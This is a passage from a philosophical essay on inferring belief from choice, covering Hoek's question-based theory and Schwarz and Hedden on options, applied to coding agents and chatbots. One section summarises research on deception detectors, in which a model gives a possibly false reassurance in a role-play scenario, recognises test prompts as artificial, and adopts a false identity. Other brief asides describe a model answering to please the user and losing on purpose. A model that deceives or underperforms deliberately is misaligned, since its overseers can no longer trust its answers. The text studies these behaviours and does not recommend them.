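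Structure alone doesn't solve the problem of names. If "Superman" and "Clark Kent" each contribute only the man, the two contents have the same parts in the same arrangement. The parts could instead be ways of thinking about the man, but then we have to say when two people think of him in the same way. Stalnaker notes that even sentences with the same structure and synonymous parts can seem to express different beliefs, as with "All woodchucks are groundhogs" and "All groundhogs are groundhogs". *Belief or consequences* instead changes the account of belief reports, so that a report can be true if the reported claim can be inferred from something the person believes, even if they don't have a separate belief with that content. This approach uses rules of inference over formulas and doesn't need possible worlds.

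According to the theory of mental sentences, a form of the representational view, the structure is that of a sentence stored in the believer's mind. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter on how people ascribe beliefs, Stich modifies the theory by replacing stored sentences with complex internal states whose parts can recur in other beliefs. For example, a person's concept of water is part of their belief that water is H₂O and of their desire for a glass of water. When someone says "S believes that p", they are saying that S has a state with the same content as the one that would normally lead the speaker to say "p".

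Giving beliefs structured contents naturally explains mistakes in arithmetic, but it makes different kinds of believers hard to compare. A developer and a coding agent might agree about every edit and every answer and still store the information in very different ways. If sharing a belief requires sharing a structure, someone would have to look inside both and decide which differences matter. Some researchers do study models' internal states, but the choices of a dog and a model don't show whether their states have matching parts. If a defender of structured contents makes the structures abstract enough for the developer, the agent and the dog to match, it becomes less clear that the structures explain why one of them fails to draw a conclusion.

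Elga and Rayo avoid this problem because their tables don't specify how an agent stores information. They compare information to a common currency that creatures with very different minds could share. In their example, two aliens of different species in a bar could have the same information available for the same kind of choice, however different their minds are. The comparison works only if the aliens face the same kinds of choice. Jack and a model can both be asked for a name and be unable to give it, but a dog can't be asked for a name.

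The disagreement with fine-grained theories may also be smaller than it looks. Elga and Rayo suggest treating a content that includes a way of thinking about something as a set of worlds paired with a condition under which the agent can use that information. On that reading, Lois has the information that the man is strong when she thinks of him as Superman, but not when she thinks of him as Clark Kent. An observer who wants to test this has to see what she does in both conditions, for example whether she asks Superman to lift a car and looks for someone else when only Clark Kent is there.

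## Belief as an answer to the question a choice raises

Elga and Rayo's access tables record which information an agent can use for which kinds of choice, but the observer has to work out what the kinds are. In *Questions in Action*, Hoek (2022) tries to derive these kinds from the choices themselves. He argues that every choice raises a question, and that the agent's answer guides what it does. For example, someone buying eggs for a four-person carbonara has to know how many the recipe needs. If they think it needs five, they buy half a dozen; if eight, a dozen.

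Stalnaker considered a view like this in 1991 and quickly dismissed it. He could see how it would apply to expert systems or the staff of an information booth, whose job is to answer questions, but not how it would explain rational action in general. Hoek tries to provide that explanation.

### Juliet's two choices

In Hoek's opening example, Juliet comes home to a note saying that someone called and sounded upset. The phone number on it is smudged except for the last four digits, 6300. She instantly recognises Romeo's number and goes to see him. Nobody answers the door, so she rushes to a phone booth, dials the first six digits and realises that she can't remember the last four.

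Juliet's going to Romeo's house suggests she believes that his number ends in 6300, but her failure to dial those digits in the booth suggests she doesn't. Hoek explains this by saying that she faced different questions. At home the question was whose number ends in 6300, and in the booth it was what the last four digits of Romeo's number are. She could answer only the first, although the two answers carry the same information.

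A simplified version shows how the choices determine the questions. Suppose Romeo's number has only three possible endings, and Juliet should visit him only if it ends in 6300.

| Option | Ends in 6300 | Ends in 4100 | Ends in 5200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit Romeo | right | wrong | wrong |
| Stay at home | wrong | right | right |
| Dial 6300 | reaches him | fails | fails |
| Dial 4100 | fails | reaches him | fails |
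| Dial 5200 | fails | fails | reaches him |

For Hoek, a question is a partition of the possible worlds, and an answer is a set of cells in that partition. The content of a belief is an answer together with the question it answers. A choice raises a question if no option's utility varies within a cell. If the outcomes are utilities, the partition derived earlier from an agent's options is therefore the coarsest question raised by a choice among them. The choice also raises every finer question.

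Juliet's choice at home raises the question of whether the number ends in 6300, which has two cells, "yes" and "no". Her choice in the booth doesn't raise that question, because dialling 4100 works in one of the "no" worlds and fails in the other. It raises only questions that separate all three possible endings. The choice at home also raises those finer questions, so if Juliet could recall the digits, that belief would have sent her to Romeo's house too. This seems right, since people who can recall a number can normally recognise it, but not always the other way round.

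One option dominates another, given an answer, if it has higher utility in every world where the answer is true. According to Hoek, an agent that believes an answer to a question is disposed to avoid options that are dominated given that answer, whenever its choice raises the question. On the older principle, which Hoek finds in Ramsey and Stalnaker, the agent avoids such options in every choice. Dialling 6300 dominates the alternatives if the number ends in 6300, so the older principle wrongly predicts that Juliet will dial it.

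Hoek thinks this improves on access tables, because Elga and Rayo specify separately when a piece of information is available, and these conditions needn't relate to what the information is about. If people acted on their beliefs only under such conditions, he argues, nobody could infer much from what others do. Yet someone who sees him calmly drinking tea can reasonably conclude that he doesn't think it is poisoned.

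### How answers fit together

On Hoek's theory, an agent's answers to different questions have to fit together in some ways but not others. One question is part of another if every complete answer to the larger question settles the smaller one. What month it is, for example, is part of what date it is. A belief state must then meet three conditions:

- **Parts.** If an agent believes an answer to a question, it also believes whatever that answer implies about the question's parts. Anyone who believes that the date is 5 July believes that the month is July.
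- **Combination.** If an agent has a view on a question and on one of its parts, its view on the larger question includes its view on the part. Someone who believes that it is July and has any view about the date must have ruled out every date outside July.
- **Coherence.** No answer the agent believes is impossible.

Hoek derives these conditions from his principle about action. For example, someone who believes that it is 5 July may face a choice that depends only on the month but also raises the finer question of the date. An option that is worse in every world where it is July is also worse in every world where it is 5 July, so this person will avoid it, just as someone who believed that it was July would. Hoek adds the "Duck Principle", that an agent has a belief if it has the dispositions that go with that belief and has them because of its beliefs.

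Views on unrelated questions can affect each other through questions that overlap with both. Someone who knows that a meeting is at three and sees that it is two o'clock may not immediately realise that they have an hour left if they haven't linked the two questions. Hoek calls the resulting structure a web of questions. It allows an agent to have inconsistent beliefs, as long as the agent has no view on a larger question that would bring them together.

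### What deduction adds

Hoek's main example of deduction comes from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. They asked one group of students to estimate the yearly number of murders in Detroit and another the number in Michigan, which contains Detroit. The median answers were 200 for the city and 100 for the state. Hoek imagines a student, Mandy, who guesses that Michigan had about 150 murders last year. When someone mentions Detroit, she says that the city alone had over 200, so Michigan must have had more.

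Mandy knew about Detroit all along. On the older principle, that belief alone would have stopped her from guessing 150, because 150 is a worse guess than 300 in every world where Detroit had over 200 murders. So it isn't enough to say that she hadn't drawn the conclusion about Michigan. The older principle therefore implies that people act on every consequence of their beliefs, whether or not they believe those consequences.

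On Hoek's theory, Mandy's belief about Detroit didn't guide her guess about Michigan because neither question is part of the other. She makes the deduction by forming a view on the combined question of how many murders there were in each place. This view must include her answer about Detroit, which leaves only possibilities where Detroit had over 200 murders. Michigan also had over 200 in all of these, so by the condition on parts she now believes this about Michigan too. She hasn't ruled out any new possible world, but she can use what she knows in more choices.

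One benefit is that Mandy no longer accepts combinations of bets that are sure to lose money. Suppose that, before making the connection, she accepts a bet that pays $10 if Michigan had 200 murders or fewer and costs her $1 otherwise. She also accepts one that pays 50 cents if Detroit had more than 200 and costs her $20 otherwise. If Detroit had more than 200, she loses 50 cents overall. If neither place did, she loses $10, and if only Michigan did, she loses $21.

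In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek gives three reasons why a deduction can be hard. A person may lack the concepts to ask the question, as King William III lacked the concepts to ask about nuclear war. The question may be too big for them to handle, or they may not know which question would help.

### Yalcin's resolutions

Hoek builds on Seth Yalcin's model, used earlier to describe the absent-minded detective. In this model, an agent divides the space of possibilities only as finely as some question requires, much as a digital photograph records a scene only down to its pixels. Relative to that question, each belief available to the agent is made up of whole cells of this division.

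Unlike Hoek's model, Yalcin's does not require an agent's views on a question and on its parts to fit together, and Hoek describes the result as separate fragments. Yalcin explains the limits of people's beliefs by the resources needed to represent finer divisions. According to Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, the number of bits needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells in the division, rounded up, so two cells need one bit and four need two.

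They argue that agents are often limited by the time a computation takes, rather than by how finely they divide the possibilities. Describing the position of every piece on a chessboard takes about 133 bits, but a player can do it by looking. Whether one side can force checkmate takes only one bit to represent, but in many positions working it out would take far too long, even if a competent player knows a method that would settle it.

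### Consequences an agent has missed

In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024) argue that Hoek's theory brings back the problem of logical omniscience. Their character Chip knows by heart that the security code on his debit card is 107. He believes this as an answer to the question of what the code is. Every complete answer to that question settles whether the code is prime, so by the condition on parts Chip must also believe that it is prime. He must likewise believe that it is the 28th prime, along with everything else that is true of 107. Hoek could deny that Chip knows his code, but then hardly anyone would have beliefs about numbers, dates or cities.

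Yalcin's account faces a similar objection. The claim that the code is prime is a partial answer to the question of what the code is, so the account implies that Chip believes it relative to that question.

The condition on combination creates a problem in Juliet's case. She dialled the first six digits of Romeo's number in the booth, so she has a partial answer to the question of what his number is. She also believes that it ends in 6300, as an answer to the question of whether it does. The second question is part of the first, so her view on the first must include both beliefs. Hoek's theory therefore predicts that she can dial the whole number, which is the result he wanted to avoid.

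Hoek's account also has a problem that neither condition causes. He still builds questions and answers from sets of possible worlds, so the coding agent that enters "prime" for 391 is as puzzling on his account as on Stalnaker's.

Kipper and colleagues consider the reply that Chip doesn't know that the sentence "The code is prime" is true. Hoek could say this, but Stalnaker could too, without any theory of questions. This reply also fails if Chip is deciding whether to change his code to a prime number for security, since he then cares about the number and not the sentence. Another reply is to add impossible worlds. This would block the unwanted consequences, but it would also allow worlds where it is 5 July and not July, so the month would no longer be part of the date.

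Hoek can't easily drop the conditions either, since he derives them from his principle about action. His derivation of the condition on combination has a weak point, because he assumes that an agent who would choose an option on its own would also choose it as part of a larger package. He could perhaps reject that assumption and say that Juliet's beliefs stay separate. But he also uses the condition to explain how Mandy learns something about Michigan, so he would need a new account of deduction.

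### A looser link between belief and action

The other main objection in *Idle Questions* is that Hoek ties belief too closely to action. Juliet might be able to give Romeo's number when a friend asks for it but not when she has to dial it, or she might forget it only when she panics or hears loud music. She can face the same question in all of these cases.

Kipper and colleagues suggest that the dispositions involved in belief depend on normal conditions, as most dispositions do. A match is disposed to light when struck, but only if there is oxygen. A belief would then consist of a set of possible worlds together with the circumstances in which the agent can act on it. These circumstances include the question the agent faces, its state of mind and its surroundings.

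Their conference paper, *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, adds the procedures an agent uses to decide. Roughly, someone believes something if, in the circumstances normal for that belief, their procedure avoids options that the relevant information counts against, and does so in time. Chip may have a procedure for quickly answering "yes" when someone reads out a list of three-digit primes and asks whether his code is on it, but none for quickly answering whether the code is a three-digit prime. This also explains why people tend to hold certain beliefs together. Most people check whether 294 is divisible by 6 partly by checking whether it is divisible by 2, so those who believe the first usually believe the second, though someone who had memorised the multiples of 6 might not.

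This proposal handles Chip and Juliet better than Hoek's does, but it loses some of the attractive precision of Hoek's theory. An observer can work out the question from a table of options and outcomes, but nothing comparable determines which circumstances are normal. *Idle Questions* compares beliefs to the fragility of vases, which helps people predict what vases do even though it also depends on normal conditions. That comparison is fair only if an observer can say what the normal conditions are before seeing how the agent behaves, because otherwise any failed prediction could be attributed to abnormal conditions.

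### One state in different contexts

On a related view, the same state of mind can amount to a belief in one context and not in another. Clarke argues for this in *Assertion, Belief, and Context* from the principle that an assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker believes it. What an assertion rules out depends on which possibilities the people in the conversation take seriously. Suppose a developer says that the server reads config.yaml when nobody has thought of start-up scripts. To be sincere, she only needs to have ruled out the separate worlds, in which the server reads settings.json and nothing copies the port across. If someone then mentions start-up scripts, she also has to rule out the copy worlds, in which a script does copy it. She may therefore stop counting as believing what she said, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

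Clarke represents a person's state by an ordering of possibilities, which determines what they would rule out in each context. He quotes a similar suggestion by Robert Nozick. Nozick would say without hesitation that a new colleague is no danger to children, but if he needed someone to look after his own child for two weeks, he would start to consider how likely he is to be wrong. Other philosophers explain such cases by saying that a person's credence stays the same while the credence needed for belief rises with the stakes.

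A change in the alternatives can have the same effect. Jovićević (2025), in *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief*, describes an urn with 45 blue marbles, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow. Someone asked to name the colour of a randomly chosen marble should say blue. Asked whether it is blue or not, they should say that it isn't. Jovićević counts both answers as beliefs, in a weak sense that allows a belief to be a best guess. Holguín likewise argues that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. On Hoek's theory, someone who believed that the marble is blue in answer to the colour question would also have to believe it in answer to the yes-or-no question, so he would have to treat these answers as guesses and not as full beliefs.

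If beliefs depend on context, it may seem mysterious how anyone can store a belief and use it later. Kirkpatrick, in *Contextualism preserved*, discusses a version of this worry about sentences such as "It is raining here", which is about Oxford when someone says it in Oxford and about Cambridge when they repeat it in Cambridge. He argues that the worry depends on thinking of beliefs as stored sentences. On Clarke's view, the underlying state lasts, and the context determines which beliefs it amounts to. But the worry applies to a coding agent that writes "the port is set in this file" in its notes and reads them in a different project.

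### When rewording a prompt changes the answer

Suppose exactly one file in a project sets the port. A user asks a coding agent which file it is, and the agent answers "config.yaml". In another conversation, a user asks whether settings.json sets the port, and the agent says yes. The agent's belief might have changed, the two prompts might have raised different questions, or the agent might have no stable belief about which file sets the port.

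A belief could differ between the conversations because the prompts contain different evidence. A user who asks about settings.json may have a reason to suspect that file. Neither instance has changed its belief, since each started from a different prompt. If the wording did act as evidence, the new answer should affect the agent's other choices in the same conversation. The agent should edit settings.json when asked to change the port, and still name that file if the user switches to the original wording. The effect should also shrink if the prompt says someone picked the file name at random.

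Under Hoek's theory, an experimenter can test whether the prompts raise different questions by writing out the options and their outcomes in each world and comparing the partitions. Adding the option "neither file" can change the partition, but changing "sets" to "determines" or reordering the files doesn't. If the system answers differently after one of those last two edits, a difference in question can't explain it.

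In this example, the answers can't be explained by saying that the prompts raise different questions. If only two files could set the port, the prompts raise the same question. If other files could too, the question of whether settings.json sets the port is part of the question of which file sets it, so an agent that believes config.yaml sets it must also believe that settings.json doesn't. Treating the answers as best guesses doesn't explain them either, because if settings.json is more likely than not to be the right file, it is also the best guess about which file is right.

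Other pairs of answers only look inconsistent. Suppose an agent wants to give correct answers, and its credences in direct, copy and separate worlds are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. It should say "direct" if asked which kind of world it is in, but "no" if asked whether it is in a direct world, because "no" has a 0.6 chance of being right. An observer could check whether the credences stayed the same by offering choices that depend on each one separately. If they did, the answers differ only because the options changed.

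Hoek's theory is more useful for missing answers than for contradictory ones. An agent might say what config.yaml does but not which file sets the port, as in the experiments where models couldn't reverse a fact. Models in those experiments often did better when the prompt listed the possible names. On Hoek's definition, the list can change the question, because the outcome may then depend only on which of the listed names is right. An experimenter could test this explanation by using it to predict which other facts and prompts will cause failures, and then trying them.

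To test whether the agent lacks a stable belief, an observer should first repeat the same prompt many times, since the software that picks each token may produce different answers by chance. If the answers vary more when the prompt is reworded than when it is repeated, and the information and the partition stay the same, neither new evidence nor a different question can explain the extra variation. The cause may still be systematic. An agent that always names the first file in the prompt has a stable disposition, but that disposition isn't a belief about the server, because the agent's answer wouldn't change if the server read a different file. An agent that fails only when the prompt is very long might have a belief that it can use only in some circumstances, as Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal propose. An observer who claims this should specify the circumstances in advance and check that they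 predict the agent's answers to new prompts.

These tests rely on the agent wanting to answer correctly. If it wants the user's approval instead, the prompt "Surely settings.json sets the port?" raises the question of what the user would like to hear. The agent might say yes while still believing that the server reads config.yaml. One could then ask it to change the port and restart the server, and see which file it edits.

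## What counts as an option for a language model, and which system is choosing

To infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, an observer needs to know what else the agent could have done. The port case assumed a short list of options, but a real coding agent could also ask the user a question or write any of countless replies. The same difficulty arises with people. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, observes that theories of choice usually start from a well-defined set of options, and that philosophers have written little about where those options come from.

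### Why an observer needs to know the options

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, points out that even someone who knows a rational agent's credences and utilities can't predict what it will do without knowing its options. The inference from choices back to beliefs has the same gap. Suppose a changed port has utility 1, each edit costs 0.1, and p is the agent's credence that editing config.yaml alone will work. Editing only config.yaml has an expected utility of p − 0.1. Editing only settings.json has 0.9 − p, editing both files has 0.8, and doing nothing has 0. If the agent edits only config.yaml, the observer can draw these conclusions:

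| What the agent could have done | What the edit shows |
|---|---|
| Edit config.yaml or do nothing | p is at least 0.1 |
| Edit either file or do nothing | p is at least 0.5 |
| Edit either file, edit both or do nothing | p is at least 0.9 |

So an agent that is nearly certain about the server could make the same edit as one that thinks editing config.yaml is unlikely to work, even though the example takes the utilities as known. An observer who also has to infer the utilities can explain the same edit with different credences by assuming different utilities.

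Which options the agent is aware of also matters. If the agent hasn't thought of editing both files, the edit shows only that p is at least 0.5, and an observer who assumes the agent considered all the options will overestimate its confidence. Schwarz illustrates the general problem with an agent who believes her options are A and B when they are A and C. If both B and C are better than A, decision theory shouldn't predict that she does C, which she doesn't know about, or B, which she can't do.

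### Acts, decisions and commands

Schwarz thinks it is almost right to say that an agent's options are the acts it can perform, but "can" and "act" both need care. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they think or want, while a hiker at a junction goes left or right depending on their beliefs and desires. Roughly, an agent can do something in the relevant sense if some decision would bring it about, and suitably different beliefs and desires would have led to that decision. Predictable behaviour can meet this standard, and AI researchers apply decision theory to artificial agents whose actions follow from their design and inputs. By the same standard, a model doesn't choose to stop when its reply is cut off at a length limit, but it may well be making a choice when it edits config.yaml.

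An observer also has to describe an agent's options without relying on facts the agent doesn't know. Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to eat a berry that is a blueberry but, for all they know, might be a poisonous tutsan berry. If "eat a blueberry" were one of their options, its expected utility would leave out the danger, because eating a blueberry doesn't cause tutsan poisoning. The option has to be something like "eat a berry from this bush". For the same reason, "edit the file that sets the port" isn't an option for a coding agent that doesn't know which file that is. If it were, the agent could choose it with no risk of editing the wrong file.

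*Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) describes Jane, a hiker who comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it, and fording it would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for not trying. He also imagines a twin with exactly the same beliefs and desires who can't cross. If options were the acts people can perform, Jane and her twin ought to do different things, though neither could tell whether she was the one who could cross.

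Hedden concludes that a theory of options must meet three requirements. An agent must be able to take each of its options, it must believe that it can, and any agent with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He argues that decisions meet all three, so Jane's option is deciding to ford the creek. He attributes the simpler view to the decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis. The blog post *What are our options? (again)* objects that this misreads them, and Lewis did limit options to what an agent can make true "at will".

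Schwarz doubts that decisions solve the problem. In an example he takes from Jeffrey, a marksman adjusts his aim to the wind and chooses between thousands of slightly different ways of holding his rifle. The marksman has no description of most of them. If someone offered him a prize for deciding on one exact configuration of his joints, he could miss out on the prize without being irrational. People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they are able to decide it.

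Schwarz's own proposal starts with a robot whose decision system can send its motors a command L, which usually moves it to the left. The robot's option is a simple internal label for L, with no meaning beyond its link to the command. "Move left" isn't an option, since a wall or a slippery floor might stop the robot from moving. The robot might assign a probability of 0.8 to moving left if it chooses the label, and 0.2 to staying put. If it learns that the floor is slippery, it can change both probabilities to 0.5. Schwarz suggests that human choices work in the same way, with "control states" in place of motor commands.

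This proposal is useful for studying language models because an observer can list the commands a system can issue without first deciding what the system takes them to mean or do. The system's beliefs about what the commands do are then among the things to infer. But someone still has to specify what a language model's commands are.

### Tokens, strings and meanings

The smallest candidate for an option is the next token. Choosing a token immediately makes the text slightly longer, and the value of that choice depends on what the model will go on to write. If a user asks which file sets the port, the reply might start with "The" whichever file the model is about to name, so that token reveals almost nothing about what the model believes about the server, while a later token such as "config" or "settings" reveals much more. Some token choices mainly reveal expectations about the text itself.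 For example, someone who writes "an" instead of "a" presumably expects a vowel sound to follow.

Hedden thinks standards of rationality apply only to decisions an agent can make at the present moment, not to sequences of actions over time. His theory doesn't necessarily favour treating tokens as the options, because a decision made now can be about something that takes a while, such as crossing a creek. But it is hard to find a moment at which a language model decides on a whole reply. The software runs the network again for each token, and nothing in this process requires a plan or commits later steps to one, though the network may still compute something like a plan.

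*What Are Our Options?* defends a rival view that an agent's options are, roughly, the actions or sets of actions it can secure at the time. On that view, a whole reply could be an option if starting it were enough to secure the rest. That is plausible for a one-word answer but less so for a file of several hundred lines, where one unlucky token near the start can change everything after it.

If the options are whole strings, the outcome of choosing one is whatever happens when a person or program receives it. For example, an automatic test might accept "Yes" but reject "Yes, it is". A model that reliably answers in the accepted format may then have a belief about that format, and its choice between "Yes" and "No" may reveal a belief about the question.

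For most readers, though, the two yes answers are equivalent. Under the earlier definition of an option as a function from worlds to outcomes, "Yes" and "Yes, it is" are the same option if they lead to the same outcome in every world. An observer can therefore group strings by meaning when the wording doesn't affect anything the agent cares about. Schwarz defends a similar shortcut for people. He thinks each act an agent can perform needs its own option, so strictly there are countless options for eating the berry. But how someone picks it rarely matters, so "eat a berry from the bush" can usually stand for all of them.

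Schwarz also rules out listing a general option alongside more specific ones that entail it. Someone who can raise their left hand or their right hand doesn't have "raise a hand" as a third option. Likewise, an observer should list a model's possible replies either by wording or by meaning, because listing both would count the same reply twice. Which of the two the observer lists can change which answer the model seems to favour.

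### A reply with three possible wordings

Suppose a user asks a coding agent whether config.yaml is the file that sets the port, and the model gives these probabilities to complete replies:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "No" | 0.40 |
| "Yes" | 0.35 |
| "Yes, it is" | 0.25 |

The likeliest string says no. But the two yes answers have a combined probability of 0.60, so the likeliest meaning is yes.

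The reply depends on how the software uses these probabilities. A program that searches for the likeliest complete reply will write "No". If both yes answers begin with the same token, a program that takes the likeliest token at each step will write "Yes", because that token has a probability of 0.60 and the reply then ends there with probability 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58. A program that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will produce a yes answer in 60 per cent of conversations and "No" in the other 40 per cent.

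"No" comes first in the table only because it has a single wording. If the model instead gave 0.20 to "No" and 0.20 to "No, it isn't", it would be just as likely to say no, but "Yes" would be the most likely string. So the probability of a string depends partly on how many other ways there are to say the same thing. An observer who wants to know what the model believes about the server should add up the probabilities of wordings that mean the same thing, unless something in the situation, such as the automatic test, makes the wording matter.

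Their sum, 0.60, is the probability that the model answers yes. It doesn't show that the model has a credence of 0.60 that config.yaml sets the port. An agent that had that credence and only wanted to be right should say yes every time, because yes would always have the higher expected utility.

### Whether a random draw is a choice

When the software picks tokens at random, the same prompt can produce "No" in one conversation and "Yes" in another. Schwarz's account of what agents can do relies on decisions that depend on beliefs and desires, and he notes in passing that it may have problems if chance comes between those beliefs and desires and the decision. Here the final step depends on a random number, so nothing the agent believes or wants explains why one conversation got "No" and another "Yes", although its beliefs might explain why the probabilities were 0.40 and 0.60.

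One could treat the model's whole set of probabilities as its choice. Jeffrey suggested something like this for people, with each option assigning probabilities to several possible acts, so that choosing an option is like choosing a gamble. But he was thinking of people who can't be sure what their decisions will lead to, such as someone who reaches for a berry and might be struck by lightning. A language model's software uses chance to select between two replies that are both easy to produce. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to leave its answer to chance unless it thinks both answers are equally good.

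The network might instead supply something like a credence, while the software chooses the reply. Or the probabilities might estimate how often people would write each reply in that context, which is what pretraining rewards. The observer can get some evidence by changing the stakes. Suppose the user adds that a wrong "yes" will take the server down, while a wrong "no" will only waste a minute. An agent with a credence of 0.60 that the answer is yes should now say no. If the probability of a "yes" reply stays at 0.60, the consequences aren't guiding the answer. If it falls, they might be, but people also answer more cautiously when mistakes are serious, so an estimate of what people would write might fall too.

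Developers can also change how often each answer appears without changing the network, for example by adjusting the temperature, a common setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probability of each possible next token and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the example, this reduces the share of "No" replies from 40 per cent to about 31 per cent. If the network is the believer, it would be strange to say that the setting made it more confident. But if the believer is the whole chatbot, including the software that picks the tokens, its dispositions have changed.

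Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar distinction. They think questions about internal representation are mainly about the language model, and questions about dispositions to act are mainly about the chatbot built on it. They also think it makes sense to study the two together, since the chatbot's replies come from the model's probabilities. If belief is defined by dispositions to choose, their distinction makes at least some of the sampling software part of the agent. The observer should then report the sampling settings along with the choices, and check that any conclusion about beliefs still holds when those settings are reasonably varied.

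### Speech acts and tool calls

People usually describe speech by what the speaker is doing with the words. The reply "config.yaml" could be an assertion, a guess or a line of dialogue in a story. Its outcomes include what the user then thinks and does. An agent that writes "probably config.yaml, but check first" may be less sure than one that simply names the file, or it may think the user is about to do something risky. Choices between speech acts can therefore reveal beliefs about the user as well as about the server.

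In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) notes that if humans produced the kind of text language models produce, we would assume that they wanted to give cooperative responses and believed their words expressed such responses. He asks whether the same is true of language models and, if so, which actions they are performing and which beliefs and desires lie behind those actions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that text has literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind it, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If this argument is right, a model never asserts anything, and an observer can't group its replies by their literal meaning.

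An observer could still group replies by their effects on readers. A user who reads "Yes" will probably leave settings.json alone, whatever happened inside the model. Grouping replies by speech act is harder to defend as a starting point for inferring beliefs, because whether a false statement is a lie, an honest mistake or part of a story depends on what the speaker believes and intends. An observer who begins with a list of speech acts has therefore already assumed some of what the choices were supposed to reveal.

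Tool calls are easier to use as evidence because their effects reach beyond the conversation. When a coding agent sends a command to replace a line in config.yaml, the outcome depends on the file, the server and any start-up script. The command is still a string of tokens, and a misspelt file name will make it fail. But two differently worded commands count as the same option if they make the same change, which an observer can usually check by running them.

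A tool call also resembles the command that Schwarz's robot sends to its motors. A coding agent might doubt that it has permission to change config.yaml, much as Jane doubts that she can cross the creek, so "change config.yaml" is too strong a description of its option, and "send the command to change config.yaml" is better. If an error message comes back, the agent can revise its view of what the command does. An observer can learn about that view from whether the agent checks its permissions first or prepares another way to make the change.

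### Acting, talking and playing a part

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind say that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps an observer predict the third. A chatbot's aims are uncertain and its actions are hard to distinguish from its talk, so the observer has little to start from. When a person says one thing and does another, their actions are usually better evidence of what they believe, but a model that only writes text takes no separate actions that an observer could compare with its words.

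Role-play makes the options uncertain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a test prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The prompt implies that something has gone wrong, then has the President ask whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its rigid posture, the adrenaline in its veins and the steadiness of its voice, which look like details from fiction. If the model took the scene to be real, its reply would lead the President to believe the documents were safe. If it thought it was writing a story, the outcome would be a better or worse story, and whether any real documents were missing would make no difference to its choice.

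Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in ordinary use, to find out how the models understood them. Most of the models judged most kinds of test prompt much less plausible than a set of prompts from real users. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety or machine-learning researcher. The researchers acknowledge that these questions might themselves lead a model to notice that a scene is artificial. A model that judges a scene unrealistic when asked may not have considered whether it was realistic while writing.

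A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity. By contrast, with the secret service prompt and others like it, a follow-up message telling the model to stop role-playing almost always got it to identify itself as Gemini again. Following instructions doesn't fully explain the difference, because telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen had a weaker effect, as did giving it a more far-fetched identity. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda think the plain statement changed the model's belief about itself, and that models may believe a prompt more readily when it is plausible.

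Their explanation is reasonable, but most of the evidence is what the model said about itself. On a choice-relative account, the belief should also affect other choices. Suppose an experimenter gave the model documentation for both Gemini and Qwen and asked it to find its own limit on prompt length. If it opened the Qwen documentation and then split a long file to fit the limit it found there, the hypothesis that it believed it was Qwen would explain its actions as well as its answers to questions. These results come from 2025 models, so observers need to check whether newer models have the same problem, and can't use the results to tell how easily newer models change their beliefs.

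### How far tools widen the options

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda partly answer their own objection by pointing out that a coding agent can take actions that contradict what it says. This partly restores the difference between speech and action that is missing in chat. If the agent writes that the server reads settings.json but keeps editing config.yaml to change the port, an observer has a reason to give the edits more weight. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda add that more natural settings also leave room for more explanations of a model's actions.

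Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, gives a graded version of this reply. He arranges systems in a rough order by how appropriate it is to use the word "belief" for them without caveats. At the bottom is the "bare-bones" model, the network without any software to pick tokens. It is passive, and Shanahan finds it misleading to speak of its beliefs, though he accepts that it encodes knowledge. Adding software that samples replies and takes turns with a user produces a conversational agent, which at least has behaviour. It is natural to say loosely that such an agent thinks this or that, but Shanahan doesn't think it believes things in the full sense.

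His reason is that the concept of belief applies most naturally when someone finds something out and changes what they do as a result. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, which a simple chatbot can't do. Less caution is needed when a system can take in images, fetch web pages or run code, and less still when it controls a robot or a body in a simulated world.

The coding agent ranks well above the bottom of this order. It can't look into a pot, but it can open settings.json, find that nothing reads the file and edit config.yaml instead. Within the project, this is very close to the scenes Shanahan describes. An observer can also compare the agent's successive choices. Its choice to look suggests that it was unsure, and its next edit shows how it interpreted what it found.

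Goldstein and Levinstein think the behaviour of language models in games suggests that they have rich plans of action, though they don't find this evidence decisive. They also think it is still open whether models' outputs are stable enough for the models to have beliefs. The rules of a game specify the available moves and what counts as winning, which removes much of the uncertainty about the player's options. But they don't guarantee that the player wants to win. If a model lost on purpose to please a child, for example, an observer who assumed it was trying to win would draw the wrong conclusions about what it knew.

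Tools also leave the problem of role-play partly unsolved. An agent could treat an entire software project as an exercise and edit config.yaml because it expects an examiner to look there. An observer would need to find choices where changing the port and satisfying the imagined examiner require different actions.

### The network, the conversation and the character

So far "the agent" has meant whatever made the edit, but several systems could fit that description. One is the trained network, which can serve thousands of conversations at once. In one conversation it may contribute to the reply that the port is in config.yaml, and in another, about a different project, to the reply that it is in settings.json. These replies conflict only if they express one agent's view of one server. The network could at most have a conditional belief about the port, such as that a project whose files look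 like this keeps its port in config.yaml. It is a better candidate for beliefs that appear in almost every conversation, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

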